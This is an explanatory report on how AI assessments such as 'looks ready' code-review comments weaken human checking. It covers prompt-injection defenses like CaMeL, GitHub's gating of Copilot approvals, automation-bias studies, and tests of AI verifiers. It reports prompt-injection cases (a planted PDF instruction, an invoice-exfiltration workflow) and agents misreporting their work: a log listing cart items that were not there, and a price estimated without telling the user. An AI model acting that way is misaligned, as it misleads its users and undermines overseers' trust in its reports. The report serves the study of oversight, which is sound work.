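CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is one of the best-known designs for tracking the origin of data. One AI model plans the work from the user's request alone, and another, with no access to tools, reads the untrusted material. Software checks where each piece of data came from before a tool may use it. In a standard test, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks under attack, and none of the attacks it was built to stop succeeded.

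But CaMeL's protection covers only actions. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the CaMeL paper explicitly excludes harm that consists only of text, such as a misleading summary that the agent writes because of a planted document. They expect this gap to grow as agents write more text that people act on. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the same gap and proposes auditing the agent's output before anyone sees it. Its example is a hidden instruction in a PDF that the agent repeats in a summary and a person then follows. An audit could search for such an instruction much more easily than it could recognise a wrong verdict on refund code.

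Girrens and Wang's later design does check text addressed to the user. It compares each item's labels with a policy for the user's display and blanks out any item that fails, but it rejects the whole plan if a tool would receive forbidden data. Girrens and Wang treat text more leniently because displaying it "does not itself trigger an external side effect". That is true of the display, but in the refund case reading the text led Tomas to skip his checks.

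Stricter display rules wouldn't solve this. If the company displayed only trusted data and treated unreviewed code as untrusted, the system would hide every opinion based on Mara's change, so Tomas would lose the correct warnings along with the wrong clearances.

### The half that GitHub gates

GitHub has had to decide several times which automated judgments should count. In 2022, it addressed approvals from GitHub Actions, its service for running automated tasks. A developer could use an automated task to approve a change that no one else had reviewed, and then merge it. GitHub gave administrators a setting to stop such approvals from counting, but let them count by default to avoid breaking existing workflows.

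In 2025, Copilot's reviews were always comments and never approvals, according to GitHub's *Using Copilot code review*. Microsoft's training page *Using Copilot as a reviewer in GitHub.com* called Copilot's role "advisory" and told developers to leave the final sign-off to people.

In September 2026, GitHub introduced Copilot's readiness assessment and the approval that can count towards merging. The assessment now appears in the overview comment of every Copilot review. The approval is off by default, and administrators can allow or forbid it for an enterprise, an organisation or a single repository (the store that holds a project's code). They can also limit it to certain files, so Mara's company could let Copilot approve changes to its documentation but not to its refund code. If a developer adds new code after Copilot has approved, the approval lapses.

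The announcement describes no such controls for the assessment. GitHub therefore gates Copilot's approvals but not its advice to people who can approve. With Copilot's approvals switched off, Tomas can still see Copilot's assessment that the change is ready, and his own approval counts.

### Someone else's authority

A permission system checks whether a requester is allowed to perform an operation. In the refund case, the agent, Tomas and Mara were all allowed to perform the operations they requested. The agent did not need a forbidden operation, because its comment took effect through Tomas's authority.

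Even an AI model with no tools could tell Tomas that the code was ready, and a permission system would have nothing to refuse.

Another practical reason permission systems don't judge advice is that they would have to redo the work behind it. A classifier can tell from the conversation whether the user asked for a comment, but it would have to review the code again to tell whether "looks ready" is true. If it did this for every comment, it would be a second code reviewer, and it would also miss some problems.

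A permission system can refuse a formal approval as it would any other operation, and GitHub has settings that do this. Any program that acts on a clearance can likewise ignore one from someone without the right to give it. Kubernetes already does this by checking who typed "/approve".

The reply works less well when the recipient is a person, because a system that checks only Tomas's authority doesn't detect how much he has read. Blocking the agent's formal approvals can even make the records less informative. When Copilot approves a change, the record lists Copilot as the approver, so an investigator can later look up everything it approved. The investigator can't do this for changes Tomas approves because of Copilot's assessment, since the record lists Tomas instead. The company still gives Tomas a chance to read the code, but this helps only if he reads it.

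### Approval by consequence

Some researchers have tried basing permissions on an action's consequences instead of the tool that carries it out. This seems closer to what a clearance would need, since a clearance causes harm only through its consequences.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested rules about four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. The 113 participants supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Participants who had set a rule in advance for each consequence blocked 20.1 percentage points less of this overreach than those who approved every action separately.

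The rules mostly postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in their group. Yan assigned some later recruits only to that group, so the comparison is not fully randomised. A rule about sending or publishing information could cover an agent posting a comment, but none of the four categories covers a check that someone skips after reading the comment.

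*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, posted in November 2026) describes harm that builds up over several steps. In its example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice data into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so the request looks harmless on its own.

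The approval screen, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, shows the user's original restriction, the exact operation and the relevant earlier steps. It then states in one sentence what the operation would do, in this case send a file built from the full invoice data. The system takes these facts from its own log of the agent's operations, never from the agent's account of them.

Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the screen on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Each participant decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Participants approved 55.0 per cent of the unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, 32.5 per cent with a full chronological log, and 24.2 per cent with the ledger.

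The log and the ledger contained the same facts, so comparing them tests whether the ledger's arrangement helps. After statistical adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger, but the 95 per cent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the experiment does not settle the question. Unsafe approvals fell much more between the ordinary prompt and the full log, which suggests that people decide better when they can see what led up to a request. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and people who rarely see unsafe requests at work may behave differently.

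The ledger would still have missed the fault in Mara's code. Hossain and colleagues count a violation only when a forbidden effect takes place, and "unsafe text or an unexecuted proposal does not count". Their log covers the agent's operations, but the refund case continued with a person's approval. To cover that, the log would have to include Tomas's approval and which files he had opened before giving it.

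Hossain and colleagues warn that people might trust a ledger summary that is confident but wrong, which would produce the automation bias the design is meant to prevent. If the sentence about the invoice file didn't mention the full data, it would in effect clear the request. They link every statement to the log entries behind it so that people can check it, but they haven't yet tested whether anyone notices when the summary is wrong.

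## Experiments on people who oversee or rely on AI

Automation researchers have long shared Hossain and colleagues' worry about confident but wrong summaries. Psychologists study the problem by giving people a computer aid that usually works and counting what they miss when it fails. Researchers have since run similar experiments with radiologists and with people who supervise AI agents.

### When the aid is silent or wrong

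In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment of this kind with 80 students. Each student used a joystick to stay on target while watching a map and gauges. They had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events. The experimenters told them that the aid could fail but that the other instruments were always right.

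The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid recommended responses that the instruments contradicted, and students followed these recommendations 3.92 times on average.

Skitka distinguishes *omission errors*, in which people overlook a problem because the aid failed to detect it, from *commission errors*, in which they follow the aid without checking other information or despite contrary information. A wrong clearance can lead to both at once. Tomas accepted a false statement about Mara's code and so overlooked the double payment.

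The students with the aid underestimated it, guessing on average that it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for students without the aid. They gave about 11 more correct responses than those students on the 88 events where the aid was right, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. At those rates, the aid would have reduced the total number of correct responses if it had failed on more than about a fifth of events.

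Professionals can be misled too. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
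|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every mammogram had a suggestion, so the gap combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, that the AI was simulated, it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and the readings had no clinical consequences. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when it supposedly came from a human expert. Tomas might therefore have skimmed the code just as quickly if a respected colleague had called it ready, but no colleague comments on every pull request in the company.

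Radiologists also seem to rely on the absence of a warning from an AI system. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of 10 breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. On the 14 of 40 cancers that the system missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the system, and their eyes settled on slightly fewer points per second.

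False marks did less damage. Among 14 healthy cases that the system had wrongly marked, the readers correctly cleared 39 per cent, up from 21 per cent unaided. Each mark came with a suspicion score out of 100, and low scores may have reassured the readers even though the marks themselves signalled suspicion. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the system placed three marks, none scoring above 35. Six of the 10 readers marked something suspicious on it when they worked unaided, but only two did when they could see the scores.

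The test contained many more AI errors than readers would see in a clinic, and the readers always worked unaided first. They also had little experience reading with AI, according to *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026). The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 10 readers.

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support, and they looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. But a cancer that the AI system missed may lie in the part they now look at less.

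### Defects that pass the checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to supervise a coding agent on six short programming tasks each. The agent wrote the code, and participants could read, edit and try out the code and question the agent. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it in. Participants couldn't see what the checks tested, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

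The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, the code had a *silent defect*, meaning it broke a requirement but still passed the checks. In the remaining two, it had a visible defect, which made the checks fail and triggered a comment explaining the problem.

Dissanayake and colleagues recorded whether participants fixed each defect, along with their messages to the agent, edits and test runs. Smart glasses tracked their gaze, and a watch recorded heart and breathing data. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in the solution and how thoroughly they had checked it.

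Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39 per cent) and were nearly as confident when they missed it. In the first of two rounds, their average confidence was 4.30 after a fix and 4.12 after a miss. Across both rounds, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 after 34 of the 43 misses. A company that asked reviewers how sure they were would therefore learn little about which approvals to reopen.

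Asking people how thoroughly they had checked might reveal more. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness averaged 4.14 when they had fixed the defect and 3.49 when they had missed it. They also spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect, compared with 5.8 minutes on the others. Neither the gaze data nor the watch data reliably indicated a missed defect.

One task resembled Mara's refund code. The agent had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing with a cancelled charge might miss it.

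In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants took at least one step beyond the automatic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 tasks they tested a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. Participants misread that evidence in five tasks, recognised the defect but failed to fix it in four, and fixed it in the other 26. Two more fixes came from reading and editing the code directly. A record that Tomas had run a test would therefore not show whether it was the right test, or whether he had understood the result.

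The seven advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of silent defects, compared with 17 per cent for the six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

After the first three tasks, participants learned which of their solutions had failed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent, although they were no more likely to do extra checking. They may have chosen better tests, but practice could also explain some of the improvement.

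Seeing the automatic checks fail may have made people alert only briefly. When the next task contained a silent defect, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds, a reviewer who has just caught the agent in a mistake may relax again after its next correct answer.

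### Summaries that raise confidence

Many agents list or summarise their steps so that people can check them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves and could step in at any point. They got the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 to list recipes and 10 of 12 to compare aquarium ticket prices. In 6 of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated the price, and only three participants noticed. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items added to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart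 held only two items.

In the second study, participants used three kinds of summary to judge whether the agent's finished answers were correct. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, and a short text linked its claims to screenshots. The third summary, called a specification, listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants identified 39 per cent of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked text and 65 per cent with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

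People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can encourage this because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but not whether the agent carried out each one properly.

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the agent's full log alone with a new interface that combined the log and the specification. Each participant judged four answers with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants made 35 correct judgments out of 48 (72.9 per cent) with the log alone and 37 out of 48 (77.1 per cent) with the new interface.

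The published averages also imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The two extra correct judgments came from accepting good answers that people using the log alone had rejected. Participants who found an error were faster with the new interface, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271.

It also made people more confident, especially when they were wrong. Among participants who missed an error, average confidence rose from 3.64 to 4.82 out of 7. With so few participants, the 95 per cent interval for this increase only just excludes zero.

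The design of the specification may partly explain the increase. The researchers prepared it by hand from the agent's own account, so any requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick, which wrongly cleared that part of the task. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may have raised confidence, but the interface also added highlighting, links and a short summary, and the study could not separate the effects of these features from those of the ticks. Hossain and colleagues' ledger would avoid part of this problem because it does not rely on the agent's account.

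### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much larger experiment, this one on approving actions. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Anthropic then compared their decisions with those of auto mode's classifier on the same commands.

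The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89 per cent. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed six that they blocked. The other figures in this table come from subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
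| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier also caught, but only 5 per cent of those it missed. This fits the idea that different reviewers tend to miss the same faults, although six commands are too few to be sure. If people had reviewed everything the classifier allowed and caught dangerous commands at the same 5 per cent rate, the share blocked would have risen only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

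The testers also did worse in long sessions. They blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. Fatigue or habit may explain the decline, or the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. Anthropic doesn't explain how the research company chose when the dangerous command would appear. Measuring habituation in real code repositories requires records of reviewers' work over time.

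Anthropic was evaluating its own product and used the results to support making auto mode the default. It gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment, even though a reviewer who refused every command would have caught all the dangerous ones. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer would.

The experiment tested prompts about actions, not advice, so it shows how often people catch a dangerous request but not how much less they check after an agent has told them something is safe. It still matters for clearances because the case for keeping a human check depends on what people catch when they check.

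Anthropic reports that, in ordinary use, Claude Code's users reject 3 per cent of individual permission requests but 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan may give users more to disagree with, and they see plans less often than requests to run a command.

### Removing a second reader in breast screening

A Swedish trial of breast screening shows that an AI system's assessments can replace much of the human checking without measurable loss. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women. Half were randomly assigned to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, an AI system helped decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram.

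*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes an AI system that gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. A score of 9 or less was therefore a limited clearance, because it removed the second reading but never the first.

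The radiologists could see the score. For mammograms scoring 8 or more, they could also see marks on suspicious areas, but only after reading the unmarked images. For the riskiest 1 per cent, they were instructed to call the woman back for further tests unless the AI system had obviously raised a false alarm. The system could therefore increase checking as well as reduce it.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the detection and workload figures. Gommers and colleagues later added data on cancers diagnosed between screenings.

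| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Catch rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI support, radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found more cancers, with no significant increase in false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings matter most for judging the clearances, because they include those the radiologists missed. The rate of these cancers was 12 per cent lower with AI support, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial's main purpose was to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent. It narrowly did so, as the 95 per cent interval ran from a 35 per cent reduction to an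 18 per cent increase.

The figures combine the two effects of the AI system. Some women with low scores may have had cancers that a second radiologist would have caught, but the extra cancers found with the system's help could hide these missed cancers in the totals. The trial also did not measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm, as Sánchez points out.

### Why the results differ

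The laboratory experiments concentrate on cases where the AI system is wrong, whereas the Swedish trial averages over all cases, so both results can be true. Suppose an AI system misses 10 per cent of cancers, and radiologists' catch rate on those falls by 32 percentage points, as it did in Taib and colleagues' experiment. That lowers the overall catch rate by 3.2 points. If the system raises the catch rate on the other 90 per cent by 4 points, it adds 3.6 points, which more than makes up for the loss.

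Experimenters include many errors because they would otherwise need very large samples. The agent's code was defective in four of Dissanayake and colleagues' six tasks, and half of the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study were wrong. By contrast, fewer than 1 per cent of the women in the Swedish trial had a cancer that was found at screening or before the next screening. The experiments therefore show that people can miss an AI system's errors, but not how often they do so at work.

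The tasks differ too. Sánchez hypothesises that AI support helps most when people can check it easily. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot, but checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In a trial with 50 doctors that Sánchez cites, those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74 per cent, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 92 per cent. If the hypothesis is right, a judgment such as "looks ready" is, like a written diagnosis, the harder kind of output to check.

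The Swedish researchers also knew, before they relied on their system, that earlier studies with the same version had found a score of 10 for 87 to 90 per cent of the cancers caught at screening. They could therefore keep the second radiologist for the tenth of mammograms that contained most of the detectable cancers. Mara's company would need similar figures for its own agent and code to choose a cut-off in the same way.

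At least one radiologist read each mammogram, and only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. Tomas was also a human reader left in the process, but he opened only one of six files. Radiologists may be less tempted to skip most of a mammogram, since the median reading in Taib and colleagues' experiment took about half a minute, according to AuntMinnie.

The Swedish researchers also followed the women they had cleared, so they could count cancers diagnosed up to two years after the last scheduled screening, including those that both the AI system and the radiologists had missed. This largely avoids verification bias, but the women had their mammograms in 2021 and 2022, and the final results didn't appear until January 2026.

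Years of working with AI could also change how well people check without it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people lose skills they no longer practise. Sánchez describes some evidence for this from four Polish endoscopy centres. After the centres introduced AI, their doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4 per cent of colonoscopies done without it, down from 28.4 per cent before. The researchers compared two three-month periods without random assignment, so a change in the patients could also explain the fall.

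The Swedish trial could not settle this question. Its radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms they would read, so the same people worked with and without AI. If using AI had weakened their unaided reading, the standard group's results would have been worse, and AI support would have looked better by comparison.

### The effect of a bare clearance

Several of the experiments compare how many faults people caught with and without something that may have reassured them.

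| Study | What may have reassured people | Catch rate with it | Catch rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | The aid's silence | 59% | 97% |
| Taib and colleagues | An AI system that missed the cancer | 39% | 71% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Passing the automatic checks | 39% | Not tested |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Ticked requirements and other additions | 54% | 54% |
| Anthropic | 50 or more earlier prompts | About 5% | About 17% |

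None of these experiments isolates the effect of a bare clearance, such as "looks ready", on how carefully professionals check afterwards. Taib and colleagues came closest, because they tested experienced professionals on the same cases with and without AI. But the AI marked suspicious areas and never stated that a mammogram was clear. The Swedish trial used clearances, but it measured how the whole procedure performed, not how carefully a radiologist read a mammogram after seeing a low score.

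To isolate the effect of an agent's approval, researchers could give experienced developers the same pull requests and show a random half of the developers an agent's comment that the code looks ready. They could then record which files each developer opened, how long they spent and which faults they caught. Both groups would need to know that an agent had examined the code, because the absence of a comment can also reassure people. A third group could record their own opinions before seeing the agent's.

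Such an experiment would require many reviews if faults were as rare as they often are at work. Researchers would need about 100 reviews of faulty changes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60 to 40 per cent. If one change in 50 were faulty, the two groups would have to carry out about 10,000 reviews in total.

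## Tests of agents as judges

When people become less careful after an AI judge clears a piece of work, the harm depends on how often the judge clears work it shouldn't. Researchers measure that error rate by giving the judge finished work and comparing its verdicts with answers they already have. Those answers come from faults the researchers planted, from people who have examined the work, or, where nobody can prove what is right, from experts' preferences.

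### What accuracy hides

Suppose Mara's company tests three agents on the same 100 pull requests, 20 of them faulty. The counts are invented.

| Agent | Faulty changes flagged | Faulty changes cleared | Sound changes cleared | Sound changes flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 17 | 3 | 68 | 12 | 85% |
| Lenient | 5 | 15 | 80 | 0 | 85% |
| Clears everything | 0 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 80% |

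Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. The cautious and lenient agents have the same accuracy, but the lenient one gives five times as many wrong clearances. An agent that clears everything without opening a file scores only five points lower.

Accuracy misleads even more when faults are rare. If 200 of 10,000 changes are faulty and each agent keeps the same error rates, the cautious agent still scores 85 per cent, the lenient one scores 98.5 per cent, and the one that clears everything scores 98 per cent. A manager who chose by accuracy would pick the lenient agent and let 150 faults through instead of 30. But the cautious agent would flag 1,470 sound changes, which someone would have to review. Testers should therefore report the catch rate and the false-alarm rate together.

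Tomas would probably also want to know how often a change that the agent has cleared is faulty. In the test, the rate is 4 per cent for the cautious agent (3 of 71) and 16 per cent for the lenient one (15 of 95). Among the 10,000 changes, it falls to 0.4 and 1.5 per cent because faults are rarer. A company can't apply the rate from a test to its own work unless faults are about as common there.

Researchers who build AI judges often report a *false-positive rate*, the share of faulty work that the judge wrongly clears. The name is confusing after the medical examples, where a positive result means disease, so a missed cancer is a false negative.

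### Planted defects in network operations

Companies that run large computer networks may divide control among several agents, each able to see and change only a few devices. After a change, something has to decide whether the whole network now works as intended. That decision is a clearance because the company may rely on it to move traffic or remove a backup route.

*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) describes a system that collects fresh readings from the routers into a dossier. Fixed rules check where each reading came from, whether it is current and whether it shows the required result. An AI verifier then assesses the dossier. The system accepts the change as complete only if the dossier passes both the rules and the verifier.

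The test of the verifier used six clean dossiers and four altered copies of each. One copy contained an outdated snapshot, and another attributed output to a command that the dossier did not declare. In the third, a later reading contradicted an earlier one, and the fourth presented a monitoring summary as raw output from a device. The fixed rules did not cover these defects, so all 24 altered dossiers passed the rules, and only the verifier could flag them.

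Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, took turns as verifier. Each assessed every dossier three times, without labels and in random order, and accepted all 6 clean dossiers and all 24 altered ones every time. A verifier that accepted every dossier unread would have had the same results. Its accuracy would have been 20 per cent on this test, but 80 per cent on one with 24 clean dossiers and 6 altered ones.

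A narrow rule-based checker accepted the clean dossiers and rejected all 24 altered ones. But Zhang and colleagues had written it for these four types of defect, so its perfect score shows only that ordinary software can enforce a rule once someone has thought of it. The models were small, and larger ones might have noticed some of the defects. The 24 altered dossiers are weaker evidence than 24 unrelated defects would be, because they repeat four defects in six settings.

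The verifier also made no difference in another of their experiments. Of 45 dossiers, 27 contained readings that were out of date, substituted or from the wrong router, and the fixed rules rejected all 27 with or without the verifier. Zhang and colleagues accept that the verifier's benefit "remains unproven". In their system, the verifier can block a change but can't overrule the fixed rules, so one that accepts everything leaves the company no less protected than it would be with the rules alone, unless someone has dropped another check because of the verifier.

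### Verifiers for agents that use a computer

When testers plant a defect, they know the correct answer, but the defect may not resemble the mistakes that agents make on their own. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI verifiers could judge if an agent that operates websites by clicking and typing had done what the user asked. They used real runs by the agent. In-house experts had labelled 140 runs as successes or failures, and outside annotators had labelled another 106.

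The Universal Verifier paper compared its verifier with two existing ones, WebVoyager and WebJudge. It also ran both existing verifiers on a newer model, GPT-5.2, to see how much a better model would help.

| Verifier | Model | Accuracy (140 runs) | Successful runs rejected (140 runs) | Failed runs accepted (140 runs) | Failed runs accepted (106 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 67% | 24% | 45% | 60% |
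| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 70% | 44% | 10% | 28% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 72% | 33% | 22% | 40% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 64% | 57% | 7% | 26% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 32% | 1% | 8% |

On the 140 runs, WebVoyager with its original model and WebJudge with the newer one had almost the same accuracy, 67 and 64 per cent. But WebVoyager accepted 45 per cent of the failed runs, and WebJudge accepted only 7 per cent. Someone choosing by accuracy would have picked WebVoyager, even though it accepted failed runs about six times as often.

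The newer model did more to make both existing verifiers stricter than to improve their ability to tell success from failure. The WebVoyager verifier wrongly passed 10 per cent of failed runs, down from 45, but it also rejected 44 per cent of successful runs, up from 24.

The Universal Verifier's advantage on the same model came mainly from how it handles evidence. It writes a list of requirements from the user's task before it sees what the agent did. When a model wrote the list and scored the run in one step, it tended to tailor the requirements to the agent's behaviour. The verifier then rates every screenshot for relevance to each requirement and examines the most relevant ones closely. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's account, the verifier relies on the screenshot. A separate step checks for things the user never asked for, such as an extra item in the shopping cart.

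The 8 per cent on the outside annotators' runs is probably a better guide to its performance elsewhere than the 1 per cent, because Rosset and colleagues used the 140 in-house runs to refine the design. It also rejected about 3 in 10 successful runs in both sets, so people would still have many flags to review.

The human labels are uncertain too. The outside annotators first judged each run unaided and then saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasons. They changed 16.6 per cent of their judgments of whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure after the verifier flagged a problem they had missed. Some may have deferred to the verifier, though a specific complaint about a screenshot is fairly easy to check. Rosset and colleagues also re-examined 30 runs that expert annotators had labelled successful in an older collection, AgentRewardBench, and found that 8 had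 failed by their own stricter standard.

AgentRewardBench (Lù et al., 2025) contains 1,302 labelled agent runs. No AI judge tested on it exceeded 70 per cent precision, so at least 3 in 10 of each judge's "success" verdicts were wrong. The share of wrong verdicts depends on how often the agents failed, and would be lower for more reliable agents.

### Judging research proposals

A screenshot can't settle some judgments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. It used experienced researchers' preferences as the answers, which first required finding cases where researchers agree.

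Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers scoring each proposal. At first, a researcher's preference matched those of others only 53 per cent of the time, little better than chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Sometimes one of them had misread the proposal, but more often they expected different results from a technique or valued different things. After the discussion, agreement was 68 per cent on the judgments they were very confident about.

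For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would pick the same proposal 77 per cent of the time. Another researcher had scored both proposals in only 50 of the pairs, and agreement on those was 83 per cent.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60 per cent of the 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the other models scored as low as about 41. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 was narrowly better than chance and no other model clearly was. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the leading models on general tests of agents, so a model that carries out tasks well doesn't necessarily judge this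 kind of work well.

Some of the models' mistakes were systematic. Swapping the order of the two proposals shifted a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though their instructions warned against this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. A code reviewer with the same habit might clear Mara's change because it retries the refund as she described, without checking whether the retry could pay the refund twice.

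A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement objected that the test was unfair to both sides because people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. Fable 5 did score higher with more effort, rising from 48 per cent on its lowest effort setting to 60 per cent on its highest. The comparison also covers only proposals on which at least one researcher had a firm view. Researchers might agree with each other much less often on an ordinary set of proposals, and a company would then have no good standard for deciding when the model was wrong.

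Models do much better when they can test their ideas. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight AI research problems while another agent ran them. By a rough estimate, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert to reach the same result. A model in this setup can learn from the results that an idea failed and try another. A model that compares two written proposals, or calls a pull request ready after reading it, gets no such feedback unless it runs something.

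### One model reviewing another

Companies often have an AI model review its own work or another model's. Adding a second verifier would not have improved Zhang and colleagues' system, because both models made the same 24 mistakes.

However, that result can't show how strongly the models' blind spots overlap. Each verifier missed every defect, so they would have missed all 24 together even if their errors were independent, and the covariance in the earlier formula is zero. Measuring the overlap requires judges that catch some defects and miss others. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* still provides better evidence, because it found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

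The same paper found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. This extends an older finding, called *self-preference*, that models tend to favour their own output. If a company uses one model both to write and to review code, the model may miss faults, and it may also rate the code too highly because it is the kind of code it would write.

Rosset and colleagues' results contain a hint of a related problem. For three collections of web tasks, they compared the verdicts of each collection's own verifier with those of the Universal Verifier on runs by two agents. One agent used Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model, and the other used OpenAI's more capable GPT-5.

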